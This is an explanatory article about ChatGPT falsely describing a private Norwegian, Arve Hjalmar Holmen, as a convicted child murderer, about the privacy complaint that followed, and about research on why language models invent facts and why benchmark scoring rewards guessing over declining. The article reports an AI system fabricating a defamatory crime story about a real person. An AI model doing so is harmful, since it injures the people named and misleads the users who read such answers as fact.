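# ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his two sons

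## What ChatGPT said about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In August 2024, according to press accounts, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, who he was. ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Chatbots had falsely accused real people before, but this case was harder to explain because the invented crime included correct details about his family. About seven months later, it became the subject of a complaint under European data protection law.

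Holmen is not a public figure. He holds no public office, his job does not put him in the public eye, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. noyb (2025), the Vienna privacy organisation that took up his case, described him in the complaint as a Norwegian citizen with three sons, whose home town is Trondheim. It blacked out his place of residence in the public copy. Newser's *'Hallucinating' ChatGPT Tells Man He Killed His Kids* (2025), citing an interview with the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, reports that Holmen has lived in Belgium since 2002 and works in a museum. ChatGPT's story, however, has the family living in Trondheim in 2020.

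ChatGPT's answers come from a language model, a program that works by predicting the next piece of a text from what came before. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, the training data, which includes writing about real people. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that its predictions fit that writing better. According to OpenAI, in a description noyb quoted to the regulator, the model learns "how words tend to appear in context with other words" and uses this to predict a likely next word, then the one after that. The answer about Holmen was about 120 words long, so the model made many such predictions to produce it, each based on the words before it.

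The context is everything available to the model as it generates an answer: the question, earlier messages in the same chat and any search results the software has fetched. A correct detail in an answer must therefore come from the parameters or the context, unless it is correct by chance.

A fabrication, which the industry calls a hallucination, is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Its wording does not distinguish it from a true statement, because the same operation produces both. ChatGPT displayed a standing notice, which the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice did not help readers tell which parts of a particular answer to distrust.

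### The question and the answer

Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, one of several questions he asked that day. He wanted to find out whether it had any information about him, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the statement that accompanied the complaint.

ChatGPT's six-sentence answer introduced Holmen as "a Norwegian individual who gained attention due to a tragic event". ChatGPT claimed that he had two young boys, aged 7 and 10, who were "tragically found dead in a pond ..." in December 2020, and that he was "accused and later convicted" of murdering both and of trying to murder a third son. According to the answer, the case had "shocked the local community and the nation" and the media had covered it widely. The answer gave his sentence as 21 years in prison, which it described as "the maximum penalty in Norway", and ended by mentioning "issues of mental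 health and the complexities involved in family dynamics".

ChatGPT's response reads like a short newspaper summary of a crime story, with a sombre last line about what the case brought to light and three uses of "tragic" or "tragically". Although it is detailed, it lacks most of what a reader would need to check it. It gives no names for the boys, no court, no date for the verdict and no source. It describes where someone found the boys but not how they died.

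The wording of ChatGPT's answer is about as well documented as a screenshot allows. noyb quoted the whole answer in the complaint and published an image of it, and the BBC's transcription of the image matches the complaint word for word. noyb also gave Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, a permanent link to the conversation, which it blacked out in the public copy of the complaint. In its statement to the press, OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT had produced the text. It said that the complaint concerned an earlier version, from before OpenAI improved ChatGPT with online search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* points out that noyb released only the one image, so the public cannot see the rest of the chat, including what Holmen had typed earlier.

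The exact date is less certain. The BBC and Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* both date the question to August 2024, but noyb blacked out the day in the complaint. Some listings give 15 August, including *インシデント 998*, the Japanese version of an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The editor notes there that this date stands for some time in August. The month is enough for most purposes, because it places the answer before ChatGPT began searching the web when someone asked it about a person.

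noyb sent the complaint to Datatilsynet by e-mail on 20 March 2025 and published its statement, with the screenshot, the same day. The legal news service behind MLex's *ChatGPT falsely accused Norwegian user of murder, data privacy group Noyb says* (2025) logged the statement at 06:01 GMT. In California it was still the evening of 19 March, which probably explains the earlier date on the report by Lomas (2025), *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*, for the American news site TechCrunch. noyb had shared the screenshot with her outlet. By 21 March the story had run in Britain, Ireland and the United States.

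### True and false claims in the answer

ChatGPT's answer mixes true and false claims, and some of the true ones are facts about Norway that have nothing to do with Holmen.

| Standing | Claim in the answer | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True of Holmen | He is Norwegian | Correct, and his name already suggests it |
| True of Holmen | Trondheim | His home town, though he reportedly lives in Belgium |
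| True of Holmen | Three sons (two dead, one surviving) | He has three sons |
| False | Two boys aged 7 and 10, dead in a pond in December 2020 | No such deaths occurred |
| False | A conviction for two murders, with 21 years in prison | No court has ever convicted him of anything |
| False | The attempted murder of a third son | Invented along with the rest |
| False | Shock across the nation and wide media coverage | There was no case to cover |
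| True or nearly true of Norway in general | 21 years as the maximum penalty | The ordinary ceiling for a prison term, with exceptions |

The evidence that the story is false comes largely from Holmen and noyb, but there is little room for doubt. If a father had been convicted of killing two children in a case that shocked all of Norway, newspapers would have covered it extensively. The Decoder reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no connection between Holmen's name and any murder case.

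The true entries need some qualification. Holmen comes from Trondheim, but the answer has his sons living there at the end of 2020, which is very likely wrong if he has lived in Belgium since 2002. The answer also never uses the words "three sons". It describes Holmen as the father of two boys, then mentions a third son in the next sentence as the survivor of an attempted murder. The total is correct, but a model writing about a man who killed two children and tried to kill another could produce three sons without any information about this family, if it happened to make all the children boys. noyb correctly calls the number and sex of the children "real elements of his personal life", but the match doesn't show that ChatGPT had information about them.

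ChatGPT could have produced the remark about the maximum penalty without any information about Holmen. Twenty-one years is the longest fixed prison term that a Norwegian court can impose for murder, so the remark fits a fixed term for the crime in the story. It is too sweeping as a statement about Norwegian law, because the Penal Code of 2005 allows up to 30 years for a few other crimes, including genocide and war crimes. Courts can also sentence dangerous offenders to preventive detention (*forvaring*), which judges may extend by up to five years at a time, with no fixed end. A reader who knows that Norway has a 21-year limit would find the story a little more believable because of the remark.

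### The age gap

The two dead boys in ChatGPT's answer are three years apart in age. Outsiders cannot check how close this is to the real age difference between Holmen's sons. noyb called the two gaps "eerily similar" in the complaint but blacked out the real figure. Holmen told the BBC that ChatGPT had got the gap roughly right, which he took as a sign that it held some accurate information about him.

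The similarity in the age gap is hard to give much weight, because "similar" and "roughly right" could cover a difference of two years or of four, and brothers are very often that far apart. Holmen has three sons, and noyb did not specify in the complaint which of the three possible pairs it meant. Silicon UK described the gap as "between two of his sons", which is a reasonable guess but goes beyond the public text. noyb's press statement lists the number and sex of the children and the home town as real elements in the story, but not the ages. The resemblance may still be real, and Datatilsynet may be able to judge it if its copy of the complaint has the figure.

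### Errors in the press reports

Several reports made the answer seem more accurate than it was or changed it in small ways, and people have since relied on these errors to argue about what ChatGPT "knew". The most consequential error is in heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, a translated German report that lists the children's ages among the correct details. noyb claimed only that the age difference was similar, and nothing in the complaint suggests that Holmen had sons aged 7 and 10, either in December 2020 or on the day he asked. Correct names would be an even stronger sign of stored information about the family, but the answer didn't name the children.

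Two sources make a smaller error about the number of sons. Holmen has three, but the AI Incident Database's *Arve Hjalmar Holmen* page says ChatGPT claimed he had killed "his two sons", and the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) uses the same phrase. The phrase probably comes from ChatGPT's answer, which mentions the third son in the same sentence. The Law Society's headline is also wrong to call the case a lawsuit, because noyb filed a complaint with a regulator and no court was involved.

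noyb slipped once as well. Its summary in the complaint makes Holmen a "twice-convicted murderer" in ChatGPT's story. The answer describes a single case, with a conviction for two murders and an attempted one. That is a different thing from two convictions, though it was hardly any kinder to Holmen.

### What frightened Holmen, and who had seen the answer

According to Newser, Holmen told Aftenposten that ChatGPT and other AI models had wrongly described him as a politician or the head of a company in response to earlier queries. Those errors did not trouble him much, but the murder story did. In noyb's statement, he said that some people believe there is no smoke without fire, and that what scared him most was that "someone could read this output and believe it is true".

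The correct details make that fear easier to understand. A stranger would have only the name to connect the story with the real Holmen, but a neighbour or old schoolmate in Trondheim would recognise the town and the three boys, and might take these as confirmation of the rest. noyb said in its complaint that the text could harm Holmen's private life if it leaked in his community or home town.

There is no evidence that ChatGPT's answer had leaked before March 2025. Until then, the only people known to have seen it, or at least a description of it, were Holmen, the staff of noyb and whoever at OpenAI handled the complaint he sent to the company. OpenAI replied to that complaint with what noyb calls a "template-answer". No published account names a friend, employer or neighbour who came across the answer. In *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, Smith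 (2025) asked JD Harriman, a lawyer in California, about the prospects of a defamation claim in the United States. Harriman pointed out that ChatGPT had shown the text only to Holmen, and argued that if Holmen then forwarded it to others, Holmen himself would be the publisher.

That argument assumes that nobody else could have got the same answer by typing the same name. noyb told The Decoder that it could reproduce the false answer in other users' accounts, but it shared no evidence. The Decoder got no such answer from ChatGPT or four rival chatbots, but it ran its tests after OpenAI had changed ChatGPT, so they don't show what another user would have seen in August 2024. If noyb is right, anyone who asked ChatGPT about Holmen could have read that he was a murderer, and he would have had no way of finding out.

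The complaint spread the story far more widely than anything else had. Holmen let noyb use his full name, and the BBC's report carries a photograph he supplied. From 20 March 2025, readers in many countries could connect him with the story, but they also learned that it was false.

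## How a language model invents a life for a name it does not know

When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it had no web search and could draw only on its parameters and the chat itself. This works well for a king or a famous footballer, because thousands of training documents repeat the same facts about them. The model uses the same procedure for a museum worker who has never been in the news, but with far less information, and its answer looks just as complete.

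### From a name to a life story

The model predicts text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, usually by a random draw that favors likelier tokens. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The program does not draft a biography and then check it against a record of the person.

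An unfamiliar name still gives clues about the person. Arve and Hjalmar are Scandinavian first names and Holmen is a common Norwegian surname, so a model that calls this man Norwegian will probably be right even if its training data contained nothing about him.

The wording of the question also matters, because "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" presupposes that he is known for something. Sentences that begin with a full name and "is a" tend to open encyclopedia entries or news profiles, which people write about someone who did something notable or had something notable happen to them. Hardly anyone publishes a paragraph to report that a man has a job, a family and no public profile. A model trained on such writing will give that kind of answer a low probability, even when it is true.

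*PhantomBench* (2026) is a set of test questions about terms and entities that do not exist. The tested models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the made-up thing meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. This suggests that models may invent answers more often when a question assumes there is something to explain, as "Who is X?" does.

The first sentence of ChatGPT's answer, as noyb quoted it to the regulator, shows how a model can build a story from a name it does not know. After "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian", the usual next word would be an occupation. Some of the answers Holmen got earlier from ChatGPT and other chatbots had called him a politician or the head of a company. This time the next word was "individual", which writers tend to use for someone known for a single event. The phrase "gained attention due to" then needs a reason after it,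 and "a tragic event" supplies one without any detail.

The opening sentence had said that Holmen gained attention because of a tragic event, so a fitting second sentence says what the event was. The deaths of two boys are tragic, and making Holmen their father connects him to the event. But a father whose children drown is normally in the background of the report, which doesn't explain why Holmen was the one who gained attention. A murder conviction does explain it, though other factors may also have made a crime likely here. The choices then narrow quickly, because a double murder in Norway is associated with 21 years in prison, and a case like that with a shocked nation.

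This reconstruction is based only on the text of the answer, because OpenAI has not published the probabilities behind it. The numbers in the table below are invented and only illustrate how ordinary choices can produce a very specific story. Some rows combine many tokens.

| Point in the answer | What ChatGPT produced | Invented probability | What else could have come there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
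| After "is a" | "Norwegian" | 90% | "Danish", or an occupation |
| After "Norwegian" | "individual" | 10% | "footballer", "politician", "author" |
| After "individual who" | "gained attention due to" | 50% | "is known for", "lives in" |
| After "due to" | "a tragic event" | 30% | "his work", "a daring rescue" |
| The event | His two sons are found dead | 20% | A fire, an avalanche, a shipwreck |
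| Holmen's part in it | He killed them | 40% | He campaigned for safer ponds |
| The outcome | 21 years in prison | 70% | Another term, or preventive detention |

Each step in the table has a probability of at least one in ten, but the probability of all seven together is about 1 in 1,300. Every other complete path through the choices is also rare, and the model has to follow one path or another unless it declines to answer. Most of the other paths would have led to an equally specific story, though a reader who sees only the finished one may well think it too specific to be an accident.

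Two facts about the case limit what such a table can show. Holmen entered the question "amongst a string of other prompts", according to Silicon UK. If those prompts were in the same chat, they remained in the context and could have shifted any of these probabilities. Also, noyb told The Decoder that it got the false answer in other users' accounts. With the odds in the table, a second user would almost never get the same story. If noyb is right, the story must have been much more probable than the table's invented numbers make it, and ordinary chance would be a poor explanation for it.

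Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to the statistics of language, not from producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. They say a system that generated whole documents at once would make errors too. That seems right as an explanation of why errors occur at all. Word-by-word generation does help to explain why the false sentences about Holmen agree so well, since each became part of the context for the next. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT produced a story when it could have told him that it had no information.

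### Why the model did not decline

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model, which continues any text in a likely way. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, often including examples in which the right reply is that the assistant doesn't know. So ChatGPT could probably have told Holmen that it didn't know.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to see how it arrives at such a refusal. They used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, the model continued with "pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

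The researchers traced this difference to features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can match to a concept. Some features make the model more likely to say "I can't answer that", and in the chat format these appear to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these refusal features. A famous name such as "Michael Jordan" instead activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal, so the model can answer "basketball".

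To test this, they artificially raised the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, which in some runs was chess. When they lowered the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words of doubt such as "Hypothetical".

In a less artificial example, closer to what happened to Holmen, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model could not produce a correct title. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The risk therefore arises when a name is familiar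 enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the facts. Holmen's three names are all ordinary in Norway, and together they could conceivably have had this effect, but nobody has measured it.

The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the unfamiliar-name features controlled refusal by themselves, raising them should have made the model refuse to answer about Jordan, but it did not. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

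Similar signals exist in models from other companies. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They prompted the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to look for signals that were active almost only for one group.

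The researchers found some signals that worked across all four kinds of entity. In the smallest model, the strongest signal for unknown entities responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". When the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma about an invented player, Wilson Brown, it declined to answer. After they raised the signal for known entities, it made up the information.

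On average, the effects of the two signals were more unequal than that example suggests. In a test with 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the unknown-entity signal made the smallest Gemma model refuse nearly every time, and removing it from the model made refusals much rarer. Raising the known-entity signal reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. Still, Ferrando and colleagues found the signals with a tool trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. This suggests that assistant training taught the model to base refusals on a distinction it had already learned to make.

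By contrast, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as one of control rather than knowledge, because the models' internal activity did distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The researchers examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared the strongest tendency to answer with the strongest tendency to decline, measured just before the first word of the reply. Components in the earlier layers built up a push towards answering, and later components pushed back, often too weakly to reverse it. Strengthening the components that favoured answering almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but strengthening those that favoured declining, even by a factor of 1,000, did little to stop unsupported answers.

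The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal seems to be the default, and a familiar name turns it off, whereas in the ten open models the tendency to answer comes first. Differences between the models may explain this, as may the questions, since Nguyen and colleagues used reading-comprehension tasks and questions without a definite answer rather than names of people. Under both accounts, a model could contain evidence that it lacks the answer and still give one. It is unknown whether this was true of the model that answered Holmen, because OpenAI has not released its parameters and outsiders cannot run such experiments on it.

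### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues study the same problem statistically, without looking inside any model. In their running example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn patterns from examples, such as how to spell "greetings" or which adjectives go with "tragedy", but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. If the date isn't in the training data, the model has no basis for choosing one date over another.

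To turn this into a bound, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and they use the model itself as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong ones) − δ.

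The judge can do no better than a coin toss on birthdays absent from the training data, so its error rate is one half and the first term, twice that rate, is one. The middle term is small because every person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities a model gives to statements and how often such statements occur. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a miscalibrated model could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

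The next step uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many people are missing from the training data. Suppose someone reads many statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person who appears exactly once. Then the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new is also about 20%. A base model should therefore give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved an earlier form of this bound, which did not cover questions or "I don't know" as an answer.

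In this result, the errors come from facts missing from the model's training data. Facts that appear there once, which the model may remember perfectly, serve only as a measure of how many others are missing.

The exact bound subtracts some corrections, which shrink as the training data grow. If 20% of facts appear only once, the formula gives a minimum error rate of just under 8% for a million birthday statements and about 18% for a hundred million, before subtracting δ. Kalai and colleagues also give a method with an error rate close to the minimum, so a better proof could not raise the bound by much.

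The bound rests on idealised assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training data contain no falsehoods, and users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as the training data do. The authors regard real conditions as worse on several of these points and expect them to produce more errors. The assumption about what users ask is plainly unrealistic in Holmen's case, because people often ask chatbots about themselves, their neighbours or a job applicant, while writers mostly write about famous people.

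A more serious objection is that ChatGPT is not a base model. Kalai and colleagues make this point themselves, with the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, otherwise replies "I don't know", and so never invents anything. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated in their sense. In its summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI also rejects the idea that fabrications are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. The bound explains where the tendency to invent comes from, but it doesn't excuse a finished product that still has it.

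A biography also differs from a birthday because its parts depend on each other and some errors do far more harm than others. The theory counts a longer answer as one error if it contains at least one falsehood, though the paper acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural there. By that count, a wrong date of birth for Holmen and a false claim that he committed a double murder are equal errors. The argument gives good reason to expect a base model to be wrong about a man like Holmen, but no reason to expect it to invent a murder.

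### Why guessing survives further training

Models still guess often, even though the second stage of training can teach them to decline. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than a refusal. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

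They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the expected gain of 0.75 points equals the expected loss of a quarter of three points. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold rises to 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an example from OpenAI's own models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains much more and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher if only correct answers count.

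They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out. The safeguard might have worked for Holmen if one answer had made him a politician and the other a murderer. It would have failed if noyb is right that the murder story also appeared in other accounts, because two matching fabrications pass the check.

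The argument about scoring is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kalai and colleagues counted benchmarks to show that common tests reward guessing, and ran an experiment to show that a changed test would favour a safeguard. Neither involved training a model under different scoring to see whether it invented less. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, and an explanation based on public leaderboards is convenient for the company, which decides what to reward in training. OpenAI could have given credit for "I don't know" in its own tests, regardless of how the leaderboards scored it.

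### How often models guess in 2026

Measurements published in 2026 vary widely, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests use different questions and count different things. The SimpleQA experiment in *Nature* tested the most capable of these models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at their default settings. Even when the question stated a penalty of three points for an error, all four scored below zero, which means that each was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it chose to answer. They would have scored higher by never answering.

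The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score at the time, but the model was wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" on questions beyond its knowledge. If this means nine tenths of the questions it failed to answer correctly, then out of 100 questions it gave about 38 wrong answers and declined to answer about five. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the argument that a model can lead on accuracy and still rarely decline to answer.

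Some models decline far more readily. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a database of linked facts, found that GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. The drawback is that users get no answer to many questions that the model might have answered correctly. Two older open models show the benefit of declining more clearly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had the same breadth of knowledge, since each gave a description that matched the entity in 38.80% of cases. Llama declined about 31% of all questions and fabricated in 30.00%, while Gemma declined about 2.5% and fabricated in 58.67%, almost twice as often as Llama.

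Models differ just as widely in how often they invent answers about subjects that don't exist. In *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 73.3%, though the more careful models also tended to decline more questions about things that do exist. Nguyen and colleagues found that, before writing the first word, their ten models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best to 41% for the worst. This leaning matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

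Holmen is a real person, which may have made a fabrication more likely. *HalluHard* (2026) used the same question templates to ask models about made-up artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was made up and had more trouble with the obscure ones. The suggested reason is that a made-up title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one often leaves a few. The test did not include people, but if the same holds for them, tests with invented names such as Wilson Brown will understate the risk for a private person who has left a few traces online.

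## How the true details could have got into the answer

ChatGPT's story correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number of his sons. The model may have learned these details from its training data, picked them up from earlier in the same chat, or invented them and been right by luck. The town and the number of sons may have different origins.

The source of the true details matters for any attempt to correct the model. According to heise online, noyb suspects that the training data of OpenAI's current models still contain whatever led to the false answer. For the details about the town and the children, that can only be true if the training data contained something about Holmen's family. If those details came from the chat or were right by chance, there is no record of the family in the training data for OpenAI to find.

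*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be right about someone because it memorised a record, because it combined indirect traces, because the name gave a clue, or because the fact is common in the population. These look the same in the output, so the correct details about Holmen do not by themselves show how they got into the answer. Some readers of this work nevertheless took a correct answer as proof of memorisation.

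### Which facts about a private Norwegian are public

It is relatively easy to find out which town a Norwegian lives in. Telephone directories list subscribers' addresses, and the Norwegian Tax Administration releases a yearly list of taxpayers with their name, year of birth, place, income and wealth. Searching the official list now requires a login, which should keep out the programs that collect web pages for training data, but in the 2000s newspapers ran open, searchable copies. Race results and club newsletters also often print a name next to a town.

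Holmen reportedly lives abroad, so recent directories and tax lists may well not include him. Older pages could still connect his name with Trondheim.

The number and sex of a man's children are much less public. The tax list does not mention children, and the public cannot freely browse Norway's population register, which records who is whose parent. The most likely public sources are birth announcements, features in a local paper, open social media posts and death notices, in which Norwegian families often list the children and grandchildren by first name. A single death notice could include the town and the names of all three boys. A model could connect these details to Holmen only if the notice also included his full name or something close to it.

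If the training data did contain such a page, one might expect the answer to include other facts about Holmen, but it mentioned neither his museum work nor Belgium. It would be odd for a model to have stored facts about his children but not his job or country, though this is conceivable, especially if the source was an old family notice.

### What models associate with ordinary names

In *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), Dimitri Staufer of the Technical University of Berlin tried to measure how firmly models connect names with facts. He took 200 people from Wikidata, half of them well known and half obscure, and tested open models on five facts about each person: occupation, languages, place of birth, sex and citizenship. For every fact, he checked whether the model ranked the true value above all of 100 values that belonged to other people.

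The ranking uses a score that tries to remove guesses based on how a name sounds. Holmen was not in the study, but his case shows how it works. The calculation starts with how much likelier the model finds "Trondheim" when a sentence about someone's birthplace begins with Holmen's name instead of "This person". It then subtracts the average gain for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Avre Hjalmar Holmen", which look just as Norwegian but belong to nobody:

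score for Trondheim = gain with the real name − average gain with similar names

A high score would suggest that the model connects the town with this name in particular. A score near zero would suggest that any similar Norwegian name has the same effect.

On a strict measure requiring consistent results across eleven wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had an average memorisation rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the obscure ones. Mistral Small, a larger model, had memorised none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 obscure people. But everyone in the study had a Wikidata entry, so even the obscure half were more public than Holmen appears to be, and the rate for someone like him should be lower. The study also did not test whether the models had memorised how many children a person had.

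In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) studied a situation closer to his. They built a web tool that let 303 ordinary residents of the European Union test GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT in August 2024. Each participant entered a full name, picked three facts from a list of fifty and typed in the true values. The participants then judged whether the model's top guess was right and whether the fact could be found online. The top guess was right 45% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between facts.

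| Fact | Participants who chose it | Said it was online | Top guess was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 30 | 25 | 2 |
| Residence | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Place of birth | 39 | 13 | 15 |
| Number of children | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| A child's name | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A sibling's name | 10 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-4o was right about the number of children in almost half the cases, although only two of the 21 participants said this information was online. It was right about only two occupations out of 30, although 25 of those participants said theirs was online. If correct answers came mainly from stored web pages, the model should have done better on occupations than on children. Guessing would explain the results better, because most people have between zero and three children, whereas there are thousands of occupations.

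In the same study, eight participants checked GPT-4o's figure for how many people they had killed, and seven found it correct. The right answer was presumably zero, which the model could give without any information about them.

Some of the results suggest that GPT-4o drew on stored information. Across all fifty facts, it was right 60.8% of the time about things that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the time about the rest. But about a quarter of all its correct answers were about the participant's sex or gender, which may explain much of the gap. Most participants said this information was online, but a first name usually reveals it too.

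The results for participants' names also suggest guessing. Accuracy was 50.3% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for the others, so a name as clearly Norwegian as Holmen's should make guessing easier. Accuracy was similar for rare names (45.6%) and common ones (50.0%), although a rare name should help a model that relies on stored pages, because fewer people share it.

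The tool probably overstates GPT-4o's knowledge. It asked the model to complete sentences that ended in the first two characters of a word. For each fact, it tried the true beginning and 20 random ones, each in five wordings, which makes 105 prompts if there is one true value. For a participant from Trondheim, five of those prompts would therefore have ended in "Tr", which after a Norwegian name fits Trondheim, Tromsø and few other places. The random beginnings tend to scatter the model's guesses, so five consistent completions could be enough to rank the right town first. For a number of children written as "3", two characters would seem to include the whole answer.

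These studies suggest that the training data is a plausible source for the town but a weak one for the three sons. They report averages over other people, so they can't rule out that GPT-4o or another OpenAI model was trained on a page about this particular family.

### What came earlier in the chat

The question in the screenshot was "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It mentions no town, family or crime, so Holmen did not supply the details there or ask for anything negative. But noyb told The Decoder that he had previously asked about his brother and had other exchanges in the same chat.

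noyb told the BBC that ChatGPT had responded to the name of Holmen's brother with "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It also acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced what ChatGPT then wrote about Holmen's children.

The town could have entered the chat this way. Brothers usually have the same home town, and someone who gets a wrong answer about his brother may well try again and add where the brother comes from. Once "Trondheim" was in the context, the model would have been much more likely to use it for the next Norwegian, particularly one with the same surname. ChatGPT could also have set one of its false stories about the brother in Trondheim, then kept that setting for the story about Holmen.

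The sons are harder to explain. Holmen would have had to mention them himself, perhaps while correcting a mistake, or ChatGPT would have had to give the brother three boys in one of its stories and then repeat them. There is no evidence that either happened. noyb treats the family details as information that ChatGPT should not have had, and it would be unlikely to argue this if it knew that Holmen had typed them in.

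Still, the public has to take this on trust. noyb's complaint to Datatilsynet does not mention the earlier questions, and noyb has not published them, although it could have blacked out the private details, as it did in the complaint.

noyb also said that ChatGPT's memory feature was off. This feature carries information about a user from one chat to later ones, so Holmen's older chats were probably not the source. The setting makes no difference to messages within a single chat. ChatGPT also offers "custom instructions", a text in which users can describe themselves and which the software adds to every new chat. Whether Holmen had written anything there would also be worth knowing.

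### noyb's claim that other accounts gave the same answer

The strongest argument against Holmen's earlier messages being the source is noyb's claim to The Decoder that it could reconstruct the false answer in other users' accounts. Those accounts would not have contained his questions about his brother. If those users typed only his name in a new chat and the answer mentioned Trondheim and three sons, the details must have come from somewhere else.

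noyb has not published evidence for this claim, and much depends on what exactly it observed. The other accounts may have produced the same town and the same number of sons, or only another story in which Holmen was a criminal. A crime story set in Bergen with two daughters would show that his name tends to lead the model towards crime, but it would suggest that the correct details were luck. It would also help to know how many attempts noyb made, since two matches in three attempts mean something very different from two in three thousand.

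The chats also need to have been new. ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a link, and someone who opens the link can continue the conversation from their own account with all the earlier messages in the context. A test that continued a shared chat would recreate Holmen's conditions in another account, so it would not show what the model does without them.

The other known answers do not suggest that the model had one fixed account of the family. Queries using the brother's name returned several different stories. Earlier answers had described Holmen himself as a politician and a company head, though some came from other companies' chatbots.

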